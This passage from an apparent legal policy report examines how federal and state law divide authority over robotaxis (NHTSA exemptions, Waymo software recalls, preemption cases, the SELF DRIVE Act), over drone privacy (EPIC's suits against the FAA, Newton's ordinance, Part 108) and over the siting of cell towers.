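- Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles that are not exempt.

The hardship exemption is open only to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, and it lasts up to three years. The other exemptions last up to two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. A company can apply for a renewal. NHTSA must invite public comment on each application and publish its reasons for any exemption it grants. Even if a company qualifies, the agency "may" refuse or impose terms it considers appropriate, so it has far more discretion than the Texas department, which must approve a complete application.

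In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute and doesn't authorize an agency to promote the general welfare. Refusing an exemption to protect taxi drivers' jobs would therefore be vulnerable in court, even though the phrase sounds broad enough to include lost jobs and traffic jams. The same problem affects some arguments in favour of exemptions. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, supported Zoox on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, partly on the ground that the exemption would help maintain American leadership in automated driving. If NHTSA can consider technological leadership, it is hard to see why it couldn't consider congestion.

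NHTSA published Zoox's exemption application on March 11, 2026, and asked for comments on its merits and on possible conditions (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and covers parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA based the grant on a finding that the car was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the standards.

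Smart Cities Dive describes this as the agency's first exemption allowing purpose-built robotaxis to carry paying passengers. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles at the time and may now deploy up to 5,000 over two years. It still needs state permission, and was working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides.

None of the eight standards concerns how the software drives. But NHTSA also imposed an "enhanced oversight condition", under which it will issue Operational Authorizations that it can update and expand as the technology matures. The condition gives the agency continuing influence over an automated service and resembles California's control over a company's operational design domain.

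NHTSA might be able to use such conditions to address obstruction, for example by requiring Zoox to retrieve stalled cars quickly. There is some precedent for conditions only loosely related to crashes. When the agency exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle in 2020, it required the company to reach out to the communities where the vehicle would operate.

This arrangement is weak because a company can avoid it by keeping the steering wheel. A Waymo car has a steering wheel that nobody uses, so it needs no exemption, even though a software fault could be as dangerous in it as in a Zoox vehicle. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) notes that NHTSA acknowledged in the Zoox ruling that its authority over automated vehicles is limited, and argues that this should make Tesla more confident it can avoid the exemption process.

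NHTSA is also rewriting standards that assume a human driver, and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. No longer requiring exemptions makes sense for wipers and mirrors, but it would remove the one federal approval in which the agency must consider the public interest.

### Recalls of driving software

Once a vehicle is on the road, NHTSA relies mainly on its power over defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if the company refuses to start one, although most companies do so without an order. The statute's definition of a defect includes defects in "performance", so the agency can treat a driving error as a defect even if no part has broken.

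Waymo's first recall over freeway construction zones began with incidents in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains the company's account, lists one on April 11 and five on April 19. In each, a car drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved its response to closures.

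On May 18, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, the company's safety board decided on a recall, and Waymo reported it to NHTSA on June 12, two months after the first incident.

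The recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software improved their recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It installed the software between June 16 and June 29, and could finish that quickly because it owned the whole fleet. An ordinary recall can take years because owners have to bring in their cars, and some never do.

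NHTSA did not have to approve the new software before Waymo used it, so the company decided when its cars were ready. NHTSA's acknowledgement of June 17, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had started installing it the day before. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and public rides returned from July 29.

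Rivers reports that, despite the fix, Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. The company updated the software again on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked closed by cones. As an interim remedy for the November recall, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways.

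The other November recall concerned manual traffic control. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software 13 days before it filed the recall.

| Fault | Reported to NHTSA | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off while a school bus was still stopped | December 10, 2025 | About 3,000 | Installed before the report, but NHTSA later questioned whether it worked |
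| Driving into standing water | May 1, 2026 | 3,791 | No final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 12, 2026 | 3,871 | Installed by June 29, but similar incidents followed |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended, with no final remedy by the end of November |
| Misreading manual traffic control | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Installed by November 6 |

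NHTSA can reopen a case if it doubts that a remedy works. In November 2026 it began a "recall query" into the school bus fix, about 11 months after Waymo reported the fix. Most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had installed the remedy. The original filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. These features may therefore have contributed to a danger to children, which is a reason for one regulator to consider both obstruction and child safety.

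The recalls still have advantages over a state permit because they cover the whole fleet and let NHTSA connect incidents in Phoenix with incidents in California. But NHTSA has to show a safety defect before it can order a company to do anything, and none of these five recalls concerned blocked fire stations or ordinary traffic jams.

### How much federal law leaves to the states

Under the vehicle safety law's preemption clause, when a federal standard is in effect, a state or city may have its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one. Governments may still set higher standards for vehicles they buy for their own use. The savings clause, which concerns lawsuits, provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

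In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered how the two clauses fit together. Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and argued that the car should have had an airbag. The federal standard then in force had replaced the one NHTSA withdrew before *State Farm*. It required passive restraints in only some 1987 cars and let manufacturers choose which kind to install.

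The Court agreed that the preemption clause did not cover ordinary injury lawsuits, because otherwise the savings clause would have little to preserve. But it held, five to four, that the savings clause did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with the purpose of a federal standard. The Department of Transportation had sought a gradual phase-in and a mix of devices, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. A jury verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have interfered with that plan. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the majority was displacing state law because of a purpose that did not appear in the standard's text.

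*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited the effect of *Geier*. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in an aisle seat of a Mazda minivan, and the family argued that the seat should have had a shoulder belt too. The federal standard allowed a lap belt with or without a shoulder belt in that position. Mazda argued that a lawsuit would take away a choice that federal law had given it.

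All eight justices who took part ruled for the family. The department had left manufacturers a choice mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth the cost, and it had no wider objective that depended on a mix of belts. The Court reasoned that if every option in a federal standard blocked lawsuits, a minimum standard would in effect become a maximum.

The closest precedent for today's robotaxis is *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995). The plaintiffs blamed two truck accidents on the lack of antilock brakes. A court had suspended NHTSA's relevant standard, and the agency had not replaced it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuits proceed because they conflicted with no federal standard. An agency can sometimes block state law by formally deciding that something should remain unregulated, but not simply by failing to act.

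For now, states can set their own requirements for driving software, and injured people can sue over that software. New federal safety standards could change that without a new statute. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A federal standard for recognizing construction zones, for example, would displace any state standard on the same subject that differed from it.

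The effect of such a standard on state permits is less clear. To regain access to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones. The company could argue that this requirement is in effect a performance standard. California could answer that it is licensing a driver, as every state does when it gives a person a road test. The preemption clause was written when nobody had to choose between these descriptions, and courts could reasonably accept either.

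The effect of a new federal standard on lawsuits would depend on NHTSA's reasons for adopting it. Suppose NHTSA allowed cars at a dark traffic signal either to wait for confirmation from remote staff or to treat the junction as a four-way stop. If NHTSA wanted both methods on the road to compare them, a company could rely on *Geier* to resist a lawsuit over its choice. If NHTSA only thought both were acceptable, *Williamson* would favour the injured person. NHTSA could avoid much of this argument by explaining the purpose of each option when it issues the standard.

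### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to restrict the states without waiting for NHTSA. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never did. The bill would have barred states and cities from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal standards. States would have kept control of areas such as registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law, except where their rules unreasonably restricted a vehicle's design or performance.

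Representative Bob Latta of Ohio sponsors the 2026 version, which takes the same general approach. The draft that a House committee considered early in the year would raise the cap on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and require companies to prepare a safety case. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

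Current law preempts state rules on an aspect of vehicle performance only once NHTSA has regulated it. The 2017 wording would preempt them immediately, even though NHTSA could take years to write a standard. A state could still ticket a robotaxi for driving through cones, but the company would have a stronger argument against a state order to prove that it had fixed the software.

The bill's supporters include carmakers and robotaxi developers, who want to build one product for the whole country. With similar aims, the American Trucking Associations supports another bill, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Congress could also include such provisions in a larger transport bill. The main candidate is the BUILD America 250 Act, which would authorize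 $580 billion over five years (NACo, 2026). A separate bipartisan draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would displace state AI laws more generally.

Opponents include road safety groups, trial lawyers and unions. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the lawyers the biggest obstacle to safer cars because they profit when people get hurt. The lawyers do have a financial interest, as do the companies that want fewer lawsuits. No federal standard covers driving software, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways to make a company justify how its cars drive.

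### Texas and its cities

States have often limited their cities' power to regulate automated vehicles, much as these bills would limit the power of states. A 2017 Texas law bars cities and other local bodies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of automated vehicles. Austin therefore cannot require a permit, cap the number of robotaxis or keep them out of downtown at rush hour. It can still enforce ordinary traffic law and close a street to all traffic for a parade.

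Florida also forbids local governments from taxing automated vehicles or imposing requirements on them, though airports and seaports may charge the vehicles reasonable fees. New York City has had more control than local governments in Florida. In August 2025, its transport department issued Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars with a specialist at the wheel.

The school bus incidents show what the Texas rule means in practice. In a letter of November 20, 2025, Austin's school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those incidents happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

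The district could ticket each violation its bus cameras recorded, but neither it nor the city could order Waymo's cars to stay away. Texas could not suspend the company's authorization either, because it did not begin enforcing its authorization requirement until May 2026. The remaining regulator was NHTSA, which had opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. Waymo filed its recall 20 days after the letter, and violations continued.

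The Texas motor vehicle department could now respond to a similar pattern. Passing a stopped school bus could well be "likely to result in" serious injury, so the department could begin its suspension procedure. A city still could not impose even a temporary restriction while that slow procedure was under way.

### Uniform rules and local knowledge

The best argument for uniform rules is that the software is the same everywhere. If Dallas and Fort Worth each required a different response to a dark traffic signal, a company would have to write and test two versions, and a car might have to switch between them mid-trip. Mistakes in switching could cause crashes. Large companies could probably manage this better than new competitors. The industry also often points out that if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, rules that slow their spread will lead to more deaths.

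This argument is much stronger for rules about how a car drives than for rules about where and when it may operate. Robotaxi companies already limit where their cars drive, and California's emergency geofencing relies on their ability to do so at short notice. Keeping cars away from Austin's schools for a few hours a day would not have required a separate version of the driving software.

Cities could still misuse such a power. A council might close its busiest streets to robotaxis to protect local taxi companies, or respond to one alarming video with a permanent ban. A state could reduce that risk by requiring evidence of a specific hazard and setting an expiry date for each restriction. Pennsylvania and Iowa already give cities a similar power over delivery robots, letting them ban the robots from places where they would be a hazard.

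Local authorities also tend to see new failures first. San Francisco's firefighters reported blocked fire engines before any regulator collected data on them, and Austin's bus cameras recorded violations that continued after Waymo announced a fix. A national agency can more easily find out whether the same fault exists elsewhere, but it needs those local reports. If cities lose all power to act, they have less reason to gather this evidence and less leverage to make a company respond.

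Federal law gives local governments one way to demand an answer from NHTSA. Anyone may petition the agency to investigate a defect, and it must grant or deny the petition within 120 days. A school district with video of cars passing its buses would have a strong petition. DiFeliciantonio reported that San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington in July 2026. A petition from the city based on the July 4 traffic jams would be weaker, because the city would first have to show that the jams created an unreasonable risk of an accident.

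## Drones, privacy and the Federal Aviation Administration

On February 24, 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write privacy rules for drones. The FAA took 33 months to dismiss the petition, whereas NHTSA has 120 days to answer one. The FAA has maintained since then that it regulates drone safety and has no power to protect people from drones' cameras. EPIC sued twice, but the courts never decided whether the FAA has that power.

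### The petition and the first lawsuit

Ten days before the petition, Congress had passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which told the agency to plan for civilian drones in the national airspace. More than 100 organisations, experts and advocates joined the petition. According to EPIC's case page, they worried about drones that could recognise faces, read licence plates and track up to 65 targets at once. They wanted the FAA to consider limits on how operators use and keep footage, and whether people could get restraining orders against drones.

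The FAA gave a confusing answer on November 26, 2014. It dismissed the petition because privacy was "not an immediate safety concern", but promised to consider EPIC's arguments in a rulemaking on small drones. When it published the proposed rule three months later, it declared privacy outside the rule's scope. EPIC sued on March 31, 2015.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit dismissed *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration* in May 2016. Judge Henderson (2016) explained that a challenge to an FAA order must normally be filed within 60 days, and EPIC had waited 125. The judge admitted that the FAA's letter was unclear but thought EPIC should have sued before the deadline as a precaution. EPIC's challenge to the proposed rule came too early, because the rule was not yet final.

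### Why the FAA left privacy out

The FAA published the final rule, known as Part 107, on June 28, 2016. It let companies fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without a special exemption, as long as someone kept the drone in sight and it generally stayed below 400 feet. About 180 of the comments on the proposal had raised the issue of privacy.

The FAA answered in the Federal Register (2016) that its mission is to provide a safe and efficient aerospace system and "does not include regulating privacy". Pilots had long carried cameras for news, surveys and films, and the agency had never regulated cameras that did not affect flight safety. The drone provisions of the 2012 Act did not mention privacy. The FAA concluded that its rulemaking power "neither mandates nor permits" rules to protect one private party's privacy from another. It cited *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*, the 1976 decision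 that ties an agency's "public interest" powers to the purposes of its statute.

The FAA claimed that it had neither a duty nor the power to protect privacy. The claim that it lacked the power is harder to reconcile with its earlier actions at its drone test sites, where it required each operator to publish a privacy policy and obey privacy laws, although it did not dictate the policy's content. It imposed those requirements under its power to make contracts on terms the Administrator "may consider appropriate", which is broader than the power it used for Part 107.

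The FAA had considered surveillance as a risk to national security, though not to the privacy of people at home. Section 333 of the 2012 Act allowed early approval only for drones that would neither create a hazard to the public nor threaten national security. Some commenters feared that drones would spy on airports, energy facilities and farms. The agency judged this a smaller security risk than surveillance from manned aircraft, partly because consumer drones could fly for only about half an hour and their pilots had to keep them in sight.

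### Is a camera a hazard?

EPIC sued again in August 2016, this time with a timely challenge to a final rule. Its main argument concerned the word "hazard" in section 333. That section required the Secretary of Transportation to determine which drones would not "create a hazard" to the public or other users of the airspace, based on their "size, weight, speed, operational capability", nearness to airports and populated areas, and operation within sight.

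In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Rotenberg, Butler and colleagues argued on EPIC's behalf that a "hazard" is any potential source of danger, including a drone that hovers outside a bedroom and records. The FAA had objected that section 333 does not mention privacy. EPIC's lawyers replied that the section does not mention collisions, accidents or injuries either, yet the FAA had interpreted "hazard" to include them.

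They also disputed the claim that cameras are optional equipment. They counted 2,876 of the 3,114 drone authorizations the FAA listed for 2016, or 92 percent, as being for work that clearly required a camera. In their view, a camera was part of a drone's "operational capability", which the statute required the Secretary to consider.

The count shows convincingly that drones usually carry cameras, but that does not make being filmed a "hazard" in the statutory sense. Size, weight and speed mostly affect how likely a drone is to hit something and how much damage it does. The word also covers danger to other users of the airspace, and filming people on the ground does not endanger those users. Section 333 then directs the Secretary to set requirements for "safe operation", wording that fits poorly with limits on keeping footage.

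EPIC's analogies have a similar problem. Its lawyers pointed out that the FAA restricts passengers' phones even though phones are not part of an aircraft. But the FAA restricts them because they might interfere with navigation and communication, which supports the agency's view that it may regulate equipment to keep flights safe.

A later instruction from Congress gave EPIC better evidence. In January 2014, well before the final drone rules, lawmakers told the FAA to study how drones affect privacy and recommend how the agency could address those effects. They presumably thought the FAA could address privacy. However, they asked only for a study and recommendations, and the instruction came with a spending law that did not change section 333.

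The FAA was probably right that section 333 did not require it to adopt privacy rules. It is less certain whether the agency could have adopted some voluntarily. Another statute lets it regulate flight to protect "individuals and property on the ground", which might support a minimum height over houses if the FAA also had safety reasons for it. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide both questions for itself, though it would still give some weight to the FAA's consistent position. The limit therefore comes from the statute's silence on privacy and the FAA's interpretation of that silence, and Congress could remove it by adding a sentence to the statute.

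### Dismissed for lack of standing

The D.C. Circuit never chose between the two readings. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, decided on June 19, 2018, Judge Sentelle (2018) wrote for a three-judge panel that EPIC lacked standing, so the court could not consider the merits.

EPIC could have established standing through an injury to its members or to the organisation itself. To show an injury to its members, it submitted statements from two members of its advisory board, one in Florida and one who described drone tests around Boston. Both feared constant monitoring, and both relied heavily on tests of delivery drones. But Part 107 excluded flights by air carriers, and both statements mentioned UPS, which appeared to be an air carrier. Part 107 therefore did not seem to authorize the flights that worried them most.

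That left a general fear of more drones. Sentelle reasoned that for this fear to become an injury, the rule would have to increase drone use in Boston or Tampa, and the drones would have to carry cameras, record what they saw, and invade a member's privacy seriously enough to count in court. He found this chain of events too speculative.

There was little doubt about the first two steps, since the FAA expected the rule to expand commercial flying and most commercial drones had cameras. The last step was difficult because EPIC could not show which drone would film which person, or what it would record.

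The second route failed mainly because EPIC prepared its case badly. It submitted no sworn evidence of how the rule had damaged its own work, even though the court had reminded it to submit some. PETA, an animal welfare group, had won standing in a comparable case against the Department of Agriculture by showing that the department's inaction on birds deprived the group of inspection reports and a way to file complaints.

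Better paperwork would not help most people filmed by drones, because the harm is spread thinly over a large population and many never learn that it happened. The 60-day deadline to challenge a rule makes the problem worse, because it usually expires before the flights the rule permits become common. Someone filmed by a drone in 2019 would have had a more concrete injury than EPIC's members but would have been almost three years late to challenge Part 107. San Francisco faced the same problem with California's robotaxi criteria, which became final before the city had evidence of blocked fire engines.

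A person who misses the deadline to sue can petition the FAA for a new rule and sue if it refuses. EPIC should have sued in time after the FAA refused its first petition. A new petition means starting again, and the FAA may take another 33 months to answer.

### What a court struck down in Newton

A drone owner can more easily challenge a rule that restricts flying. Newton, a city near Boston, began discussing drone rules in 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy, and adopted them in December 2016. Violators would get one warning and then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident and FAA-certified drone pilot, challenged four of the provisions.

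In September 2017, Judge Young (2017), in *Singer v. City of Newton*, held that federal law preempted all four.

| Newton's rule | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners must register every drone with the city clerk | Preempted | The FAA claimed sole authority over registration, and Newton had not obtained its approval |
| No flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission | Preempted | Combined with the rule on city property, it amounted to a ban on drones |
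| No flights at any height over city property without permission | Preempted | It also reached into navigable airspace |
| No flights beyond the operator's sight | Preempted | It interfered with FAA safety rules, which allow visual observers and waivers |
| No surveillance, and no intrusion where people reasonably expect privacy | Survived | Singer did not challenge it |

The FAA generally keeps small drones below 400 feet, so Newton's ban on flights below that height left them almost nowhere to fly. Although Newton had good reasons for the ban, a court struck it down because it controlled so much of the airspace.

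Young did not accept Singer's broader argument that only the federal government may regulate drones. In its explanation of Part 107, the FAA had written that state or local law might be the best way to handle some matters, such as privacy. The agency's refusal to protect privacy thus helped cities argue that they could protect it themselves.

The case only weakly supports local privacy rules, though. The surveillance ban survived only because nobody challenged it, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Newton appealed but later asked the higher court to dismiss the case, according to Rupprecht Law's *Michael Singer v City Newton*. Young noted that the city was free to redraft the ordinance.

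### What the FAA leaves to states and cities

The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2023) sets out the agency's current position. The agency claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at any altitude. States and cities may not license drone pilots, create drone routes or require safety equipment such as geofencing, nor may they copy federal safety rules and enforce them as their own.

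States and cities may generally pass laws on privacy, trespass, voyeurism, harassment and land use. They may decide where drones take off and land, and require police to get a warrant before using one for surveillance. They may also protect landowners from low flights that substantially interfere with their use of the property. The FAA objects less to laws about what people do with drones than to laws about where drones fly.

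The FAA thinks a city could probably keep drones out of the low airspace over a park or school to protect privacy, but that federal law would very likely preempt a citywide ban. The same restriction over a school would be vulnerable to preemption if the city justified it by the risk of a drone falling on a child. As with California's nuclear moratorium, the reason for a law can determine whether federal law preempts it.

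The FAA has softened its guidance on registration. In Newton's case, its earlier guidance said that no state or city could add its own registration requirement without FAA approval. The 2023 version accepts purely administrative registration that does not regulate safety or airspace.

Commercial operators get extra protection from the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which preempts state and local laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of an air carrier with federal economic authority. A city might therefore be able to enforce a restriction on flights over a school against a hobbyist but not against a delivery company. This is the FAA's interpretation, and a court could disagree in a particular case.

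### Flights that nobody watches

Part 107 was written for drones that someone on the ground can see. To fly farther, companies have needed waivers and exemptions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, criticizes this system as a patchwork that limits growth. On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond line of sight routine. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and flying at up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

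The proposal relies heavily on automation. It would make the company responsible for its flights instead of requiring a licensed pilot for each drone. Company staff would supervise the drones and intervene when necessary. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones under a permit, but a larger fleet would require a certificate, which involves closer FAA review. Under a companion set of rules, Part 146, the FAA would certify automated data services that support the flights.

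The outline of the proposal in FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) lists operations, manufacturing, separation from other aircraft, authorizations, security and record keeping, but not privacy. The agency also published a privacy impact assessment, FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS) Operations*. Federal agencies write these assessments about personal information that their own programmes handle, so the name may mislead people who worry about cameras overhead. The assessment for Part 107 examined data about pilots and drone operators. In October 2025, EPIC's *APA Comments* (2025) again urged the FAA to consider surveillance.

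Part 108 would weaken some of the FAA's earlier arguments. In 2016 the agency played down the risk of spying partly because a pilot had to stay within sight of the drone. It also described cameras as unrelated to safe flight, which was reasonable when a person on the ground was watching for obstacles. A drone that flies itself across a city may need its cameras to avoid trees and power lines. The FAA would then have to assess those cameras as safety equipment, but it still would not clearly have the authority to make a company delete the footage.

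The FAA treats noise differently from privacy. Its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) lists Part 36, which contains the agency's aircraft noise standards, among the regulations affected. Noise does not make a drone more likely to crash, but Congress has expressly told the FAA to protect public health and welfare from aircraft noise, so the FAA is not only a safety agency. The noise law also supports the agency's position on privacy, because it shows that Congress can expressly make the FAA responsible for a harm other than crashes when it wants to.

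The FAA's outline does not mention state or local law, so the 2023 guidance remains the best indication of what towns could do about Part 108 flights. A town that finds drones too loud could use zoning to decide where a delivery company puts its depot. It probably could not set its own noise limit for the drones, because the FAA regulates aircraft noise at its source.

Much of the recent argument over Part 108 has concerned collisions. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule would require some manned aircraft to give way to drones if the aircraft did not broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comments on that provision in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since July 10. The statutory deadline is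 December 7, and the FAA had not published the rule by December 3.

Publication will start a new 60-day period for lawsuits. Opponents would have a better chance of showing standing than EPIC had in 2018, because Part 108 is designed to authorize the kind of delivery flights that the court thought Part 107 excluded. Someone who lives under an existing delivery route and can show that the drones record what they pass over would have to prove a much shorter chain of events. Winning on the merits would still be difficult unless a statute required the FAA to consider privacy.

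### Whether state privacy law fills the gap

By the FAA's count, at least 44 states have passed drone laws since 2013, but these cover subjects as different as firefighting and contraband deliveries to prisons. California and Florida have two of the more substantial privacy laws.

California's legislature extended section 1708.8 of the Civil Code to airspace in 2015. The section lets people sue someone who knowingly enters the air above their land without permission in order to record them in a "private, personal, or familial activity", if the intrusion would be offensive to a reasonable person. A court can award up to three times the victim's losses and impose a fine of $5,000 to $50,000. The governor vetoed a separate bill that year that would have treated most unauthorized flights below 350 feet over private land as trespass. The FAA's 2023 guidance lists a proposal of that kind as an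 example of a law that raises preemption problems.

Since July 2015, section 934.50 of the Florida Statutes has prohibited private drone surveillance of people on private property without written consent. The law presumes that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy if nobody at ground level could lawfully see them, even if a drone could. Victims can seek damages and a court order to stop the surveillance.

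Both laws deal fairly well with EPIC's example of a drone outside a bedroom window, but poorly with a delivery fleet that films every garden along its route. California's rule on entering airspace applies to someone who enters in order to record a person, whereas a delivery company enters to drop off a parcel. Florida's law requires an intent to conduct surveillance, and it exempts cargo delivery and images needed for safe navigation. Those exemptions are understandable, but they exclude much of the filming that Part 108 would make routine.

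Neither law requires a company to get a privacy permit or lets a state official suspend its flights because of how it handles footage. The victim usually has to notice the drone, find out who operates it and pay for a lawsuit. Most drones must now broadcast an identification code, but ordinary people cannot use it to look up the owner's name.

Federal consumer law helps a little. In 2018 Congress made it an unfair and deceptive practice, enforceable by the Federal Trade Commission, for a commercial drone operator to violate its own privacy policy. But Congress only encouraged operators to have such a policy, so a company can avoid this rule by not writing one. State law covers deliberate spying but not most automated filming.

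| Event | Date | Time since EPIC's petition |
|---|---|---|
| FAA dismisses the petition | November 26, 2014 | 2 years 9 months |
| Florida's ban on private drone surveillance takes effect | July 1, 2015 | 3 years 4 months |
| California's airspace amendment takes effect | January 1, 2016 | 3 years 10 months |
| FAA publishes Part 107 without privacy rules | June 28, 2016 | 4 years 4 months |
| D.C. Circuit dismisses the second lawsuit | June 19, 2018 | 6 years 3 months |
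| FAA proposes Part 108 | August 7, 2025 | 13 years 5 months |
| Final Part 108 still under White House review, and no FAA rule limits what drones may film | December 3, 2026 | 14 years 9 months |

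## Cell towers and the ban on weighing radio emissions

The FAA inferred that it could not protect privacy because its statute did not mention privacy, but Congress stated the limit on cell tower regulation explicitly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars states and cities from regulating where or how companies build wireless facilities "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the facilities meet the emission rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). This ban, in section 332(c)(7)(B)(iv) of title 47 of the U.S. Code, is the clearest example of a forbidden factor in US permitting law.

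A city must therefore accept the FCC's judgment about how much radio energy is safe. The FCC adopted its limits in 1996 and still uses them, although a federal court held in 2021 that the agency had not properly explained why they remain adequate. The scientific evidence does not show that towers make people ill. The problem is procedural, because only the FCC may act on new evidence and it has been slow to review any.

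### What a city may still weigh

Cities otherwise keep their zoning power over towers, but the same part of the Act sets a few more conditions. They may not unreasonably favour one phone company over another or effectively prohibit wireless service. They must decide within a reasonable time, and they must put any refusal in writing and support it with "substantial evidence contained in a written record". The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a city may give its reasons in a separate document, such as detailed minutes, if it issues that document at essentially the same time as the refusal.

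The substantial evidence test is fairly easy for a city to pass. A judge who would have approved the tower must still uphold the refusal if the record as a whole supports it. A council can object that a tower is too tall for its surroundings, will lower property values or will have noisy generators. It can also prefer antennas on existing buildings. Judges give cities no such deference on the other conditions, including the ban on weighing emissions.

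The FCC has defined "a reasonable period of time" as a set number of days. Its 2018 order gives cities 60 days to decide on a small antenna on an existing structure and 90 days if the structure is new (Telecompetitor, 2018). For larger facilities, the deadlines are 90 and 150 days. In September 2025 the agency began to consider tightening these deadlines, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* reports that the agency scheduled final action for November 2026. The FCC's notice, *Build America* (2025), describes the aim as freeing towers from "unlawful regulatory burdens". A bill, *H.R. 2289* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would replace this part of the Act.

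The ban refers to "environmental effects" and does not mention health. Opponents of towers argued that cities could therefore still protect people's health, and they asked the Supreme Court to consider the question. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2000) sets out that question. The Court declined to hear the case, and judges have generally treated the ban as covering health effects.

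Local officials often learn about the ban from a short memo. Knox Planning's *Wireless Towers*, written for a planning commission in Tennessee, quotes the provision and tells members that local agencies have no authority to make "any decisions on tower siting based on radiation effects". That is slightly too broad, because the ban protects only towers that comply with the federal emissions limits. A city can presumably refuse a tower that exceeds them.

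### One forbidden reason in Loudoun County

In October 2011, a Virginia county refused T-Mobile permission for two disguised cell towers, according to the court opinion in *T-Mobile Northeast LLC v. The Loudoun County Board of Supervisors* (FindLaw). One would have looked like a bell tower beside a church, and the other like a silo on a farm. The county's planning commission had recommended approving both.

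The supervisors voted on the bell tower on October 4. Residents had complained about its size, the noise of its machinery, its effect on their property values and the possible danger from radio emissions. In its written refusal, the board mentioned only the location and the impact on neighbouring homes.

The supervisors voted on the silo 13 days later. T-Mobile had reduced its planned height from 125 feet to 90, but several supervisors still disliked its appearance and thought the company could use other sites. Supervisor Miller then asked the board to add the "negative environmental impact" of radio emissions to its reasons. He told the board he knew federal law prohibited this, but he wanted a court to decide whether local officials could consider something that "Congress closed its eyes to 15 years ago". He also accused other local governments of refusing towers for the same reason and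 hiding it, telling the board, "They lie." The board accepted his amendment and refused the silo by seven votes to two.

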